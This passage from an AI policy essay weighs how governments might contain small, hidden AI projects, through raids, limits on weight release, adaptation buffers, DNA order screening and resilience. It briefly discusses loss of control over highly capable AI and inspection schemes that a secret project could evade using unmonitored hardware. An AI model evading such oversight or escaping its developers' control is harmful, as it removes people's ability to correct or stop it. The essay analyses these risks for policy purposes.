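An arrest warns everyone who worked with the suspect. Investigators therefore often wait until they can search several places at once, but waiting can allow serious harm. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the Netherlands had considered arresting Khan in 1975, but that the CIA had asked it to let him continue so that the agency could follow him. If Lubbers remembered correctly, the decision to wait allowed decades of proliferation. The later surveillance that broke up the network went better, though Libya received equipment while it was under way.

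Authorities have less time to wait with AI, because a small team can finish post-training within weeks. They may also learn less by waiting, since many small projects have no network outside the team. A sensible order is to have cloud providers and sellers preserve their records, ask a court to forbid those companies to tell the customer, and then search every known site on the same day. A polite letter could alert the team before the search, so officials need to decide early whether they are dealing with a careless researcher or a conspiracy.

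### Copies, published methods and second attempts

Copies of a project's files can survive elsewhere after authorities seize its computers. Swiss members of Khan's network kept digital drawings of centrifuges and of a compact nuclear warhead. Investigators found the drawings after the network collapsed but could not establish who else had them. A trained model can spread in the same way. A recall order from the AI Office would not reach copies that strangers have already downloaded, so stopping the developer of a dangerous model after it becomes public mostly prevents the next version.

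Published methods are at least as hard to recover. In 1979, the American government got a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. While the case continued, a newspaper published a letter with much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. A paper on efficient training would probably have thousands of readers before the government could ask for a court order.

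A group can also start again after authorities shut it down. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, a gang that encrypted companies' files and demanded ransoms. The gang announced new servers within a week. The operation still hurt LockBit, because police had exposed its partners and many of them stopped trusting the gang. A small AI group that loses its chips can download the same base model and rent replacement chips for about $58,000 a month, if it still has the money and none of its members are in custody.

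Courts can make a second attempt harder if someone has been charged or convicted. The American hacker Kevin Mitnick left prison in January 2000 on condition that he not use computers or the internet for three years without his probation officer's permission. A judge could similarly forbid a convicted person to rent AI chips or train models. If a project broke no law, no court can impose such a condition, and its members may resume work immediately.

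## What protects against small projects that are never found?

Authorities will never find some small projects, and others will start again after a raid. Governments can still limit the damage without knowing where a project is. They can slow the spread of the models and methods that small projects start from, and use the extra time to build defences.

### Keeping weights and methods from spreading

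A project with sixteen chips depends heavily on larger developers' work. If a company keeps its weights private, a small group can get them only through theft or a leak. Scher suggests tighter security at AI companies, and rules and norms on releasing weights, to slow the spread of models that can do AI research. He doubts that company security would withstand a well-resourced state. Most low-resource actors are far less capable of stealing weights, so good security would probably stop them, unless somebody else stole the weights and posted them online.

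Model weights have leaked without any break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted the weights on a public forum. A year later, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither model was dangerous, but both cases suggest that the number of people with access matters as much as security against break-ins.

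Limits on open-weight releases would affect small projects more, because most start from a downloaded model. Nobody can recall published weights, so *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) recommends that developers of advanced models share the weights only with responsible researchers, under controlled access.

Limiting the publication of model weights would hinder open research. Much work on how models function internally requires the weights, which a hosted service doesn't provide, and somebody would have to decide who counts as responsible. A national limit would also fail as soon as a capable developer in another country published a similar model, so the least cautious developer largely determines how long the delay lasts. A temporary limit on models that have shown a dangerous skill in tests seems easier to defend than a general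 ban.

Methods are harder to keep from spreading than model weights. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. That August, two graduate students published their own version, which they said took about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November. Large developers have since become much more secretive, partly for commercial reasons, and OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. But Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure. He thinks that even if the leading companies neither published nor leaked anything, outsiders could learn what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier.

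Scher also considers requiring researchers in high-risk fields to submit their results to inspectors before publication. The precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons designs secret by default. But computer scientists often work semi-publicly, in shared code that strangers correct and reuse. A review would slow this work for thousands of harmless researchers and would miss a hidden group that never meant to publish.

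MIRI's draft treaty includes a check that could hinder a hidden project without finding it. Inspectors would review the code for any training run above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips and compare it with a list of approved techniques. A group that had secretly invented a better method couldn't test it at scale on those chips without revealing it. The group could still use its own unmonitored hardware.

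### Who gets a new capability first

Pilz and colleagues explain why there is usually some time to prepare. They combine cheaper chips and better algorithms into a single measure, compute efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute:

performance = algorithmic efficiency (chip price-performance (investment))

Over time, a given level of AI performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it (the "access effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The same budget also buys a better model (the "performance effect"), which helps the largest developers too.

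Suppose that a large developer spends $1 billion on training compute, a mid-sized company spends $10 million and a small group spends $500,000. If compute efficiency rises fourfold a year, the company can match the large developer's current model in 3.3 years and the group can in about 5.5. By then, the large developer's unchanged budget will buy what $2 trillion would buy today, and it will have encountered each new capability, including the dangerous ones, before the other two.

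This simple version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time and that people use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Large developers have greatly increased their spending and keep some methods secret, which lengthens the lag, while open-weight releases and theft can end it immediately. The model is conceptual and doesn't measure how long the lag is.

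A lead in performance also matters less in fields where better models stop being more useful, as happened with reading handwritten digits, although a large developer could still run far more copies of its model in defence. Some dangerous capabilities may not appear in the largest models first. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Sixteen H100s could do that in a little over four hours. If a specialised model of that size turned out to be dangerous, nobody would have had advance warning from the largest models.

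### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy on this lag in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She distinguishes policies that target the frontier, wherever it is, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. Frontier models need huge clusters, which an authority can watch. A fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so controls on it have to become more and more invasive to have any effect. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to investigate anyone who owns a large enough plot of land.

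Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, a government knows roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare by training power grid operators, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring and planning for recovery after an attack. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these measures as illustrations.

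Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Toner therefore supports limited delays, including the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She rejects keeping a capability from everyone indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do.

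### A flaw in the software of 1,000 water utilities

Suppose a leading developer discovers in testing that its new model can break into the control software of 1,000 water utilities. The developer keeps the weights private and warns the government and the software's maker. With the model's help, the maker finds the flaws and has a fix ready after two months. Each month after that, 20% of the utilities that are still vulnerable install the fix. Twelve months after the discovery, another company publishes an open-weight model with the same skill, and small groups everywhere can download it.

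The share of utilities still exposed at that point is

exposed share = (1 − monthly installation rate)^(lag in months − months needed to build the fix)

With these assumptions, 107 utilities remain open to attack, a share of 0.8^10, or about 11%. The table shows the result for other lags and installation rates.

| Lag before small actors have the capability | 10% install each month | 20% install each month | 40% install each month |
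|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 66% exposed | 41% | 13% |
| 12 months | 35% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 24 months | 10% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |

Doubling the installation rate from 20% to 40% helps about as much as doubling the lag from one year to two, without restricting anyone's research. Early testing also matters because, as Pilz and colleagues warn, developers may not notice every dangerous capability right away. If the developer in this example notices four months late, 26% of the utilities are still exposed when the open model arrives.

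Real organisations install fixes less reliably than a constant monthly rate implies, because the last to install them are often those with the fewest staff. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts.

Frontier models can shorten the first stage, finding flaws. In a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to an unreleased model to look for flaws in their own products. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, most of them still unfixed. The company's own account suggests that repairing flaws and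 installing the fixes will take longer than finding them.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to a hopeful precedent in software security. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals and small government agencies also need such help. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time teenagers could take down major shopping sites.

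### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Some harms can't be fixed with an update. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Governments can instead control the materials an attacker would need. These controls work the same way whether the attacker used a thousand chips, a laptop or no AI at all.

The most developed example is the screening of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialised companies or print on benchtop machines. The supplier's software compares each order with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier looks into the customer, institution and intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the industry relies mostly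 on voluntary promises, and that a supplier may win an order by skipping the checks.

The White House replaced part of that system on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. Those suppliers must:

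- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify their customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years
- sell only benchtop machines that refuse any job a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use

The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. A researcher who breaks them can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

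The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a low-resource actor is most likely to be among them. Suppliers that also serve federally funded customers may decide to screen everybody, but they don't have to. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, cites Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use and that scientists have other ways to alter DNA. It also reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding.

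American rules also don't apply abroad, although *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt them anyway to keep access to the American market. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have similar efforts.

Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to make gene synthesis providers screen all orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and suppliers such as Gammack's are also asking for it. The main obstacle is therefore probably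 a lack of time in Congress rather than organised opposition.

Even a successful screening system would miss some orders. Monrad and colleagues' *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), from the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio, sets 2030 targets for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and for 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If those rates were independent and orders went to suppliers at random, screening would catch about 72% of dangerous orders. That would be a large improvement, but Gronvall is right that governments should also pay for vaccines and prepare hospitals.

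AI makes it necessary to keep updating screening software, because most of it looks for resemblance to known threats. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some protein sequences redesigned by AI could get past the software in computer tests, though it didn't show that the designs would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. This is a small-scale example of an adaptation buffer working.

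Screening can also lead investigators to a project they had no other way of finding. Under the new policy, screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. An order for part of a dangerous pathogen is much stronger evidence of the buyer's purpose than the purchase of two servers is.

### Resilience or non-proliferation?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the broader case for defences of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In their 2026 essay, they argue that non-proliferation relies on a single chokepoint and could collapse after one breakthrough that makes training cheap, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

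They also object that seriously enforcing non-proliferation would mean restricting open-weight models, and perhaps hosted ones too, and letting the government decide what researchers may publish. The burden would fall mostly on people who had harmed nobody. Like Bostrom, they point to the American government's failed attempts to restrict encryption. They accept that modest measures, such as testing models before release, could give defenders more time. Some arms control specialists have also lost confidence in nuclear-style safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that these safeguards no longer suffice once capable models run on local hardware.

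This case is weakest on timing. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most. If they are right, restrictions gain little, but utilities and hospitals also have little time to prepare. In the water example, a six-month lag leaves 41% of utilities exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that American governments have been poor at the slow, coordinated work that resilience needs. The short gap is therefore a reason to start preparing before anyone has demonstrated a dangerous capability, and to accept some delay in releasing models that have already shown one.

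Resilience is much harder to achieve against loss of control over a highly capable system, and Toner excludes this case from her argument. She says people have long experience of adapting to criminals with new weapons, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. A buffer is useful only if there are defences to build during it, and nobody has an equivalent of a software update for a system that its developers can't control. Pilz and colleagues add that such models would be hard to use for defence. Even if a leading developer recognised the danger and shelved its model, falling costs would eventually let somebody less careful build another.

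If Byrnes is right that a small team could find a wholly new route to superintelligence, there may be no buffer, because the dangerous system wouldn't appear at the frontier first. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments prepare ways to restrict intolerably dangerous models, such as moratoria on specific research, though they doubt that even global coordination would fully control the spread of such models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures based on the assumption that superintelligence can't be controlled will make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

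Neither side can settle this with evidence from past technologies, because they disagree about whether AI resembles those technologies. But the disagreement is about loss of control, and governments don't need to resolve it before they screen DNA orders or repair hospital software. Toner complains that some advocates of non-proliferation talk about terrorists when they are at least as worried about losing control of AI. A legislature considering permanent limits on research should ask for the case based on loss of control, because the threat of misuse alone doesn't justify such limits.

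### A supervised project that imitates a hidden one

To prepare in time, an authority needs to know roughly what hidden projects can do. The supervised "shadow" project that MIRI discusses could help it estimate this. The case for such a project gets stronger the longer a halt on AI development lasts, because after ten or twenty years without a shadow project, officials would have little idea how far a secret project could have got.

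The idea sometimes seems to MIRI like ordinary security practice, in which a company pays people to attack its own network, and sometimes like risking disaster to pursue a threat that may not exist. MIRI argues that if inspectors could safely supervise work towards superintelligence, the world wouldn't need to ban that work. It considers the chance of losing control unacceptably high even with supervision.

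That objection hardly applies to a small team that only post-trains published models, as many groups already do without supervision. But the team could produce the weights and instructions that a malicious group would want. The authority would have to keep them as secure as the most sensitive frontier models and delete them after testing.

If one shadow team failed to find a dangerous improvement, that would also be only weak evidence that hidden groups would fail. If each group with sixteen chips had a 5% chance of discovering the improvement, a single shadow team would miss it 95% of the time, but the chance that at least one of twenty hidden groups found it would be 64%. Several shadow teams with different approaches would give a better estimate, but more people would know the result. If any of the teams succeeds, the authority should assume that the buffer for that capability has ended.
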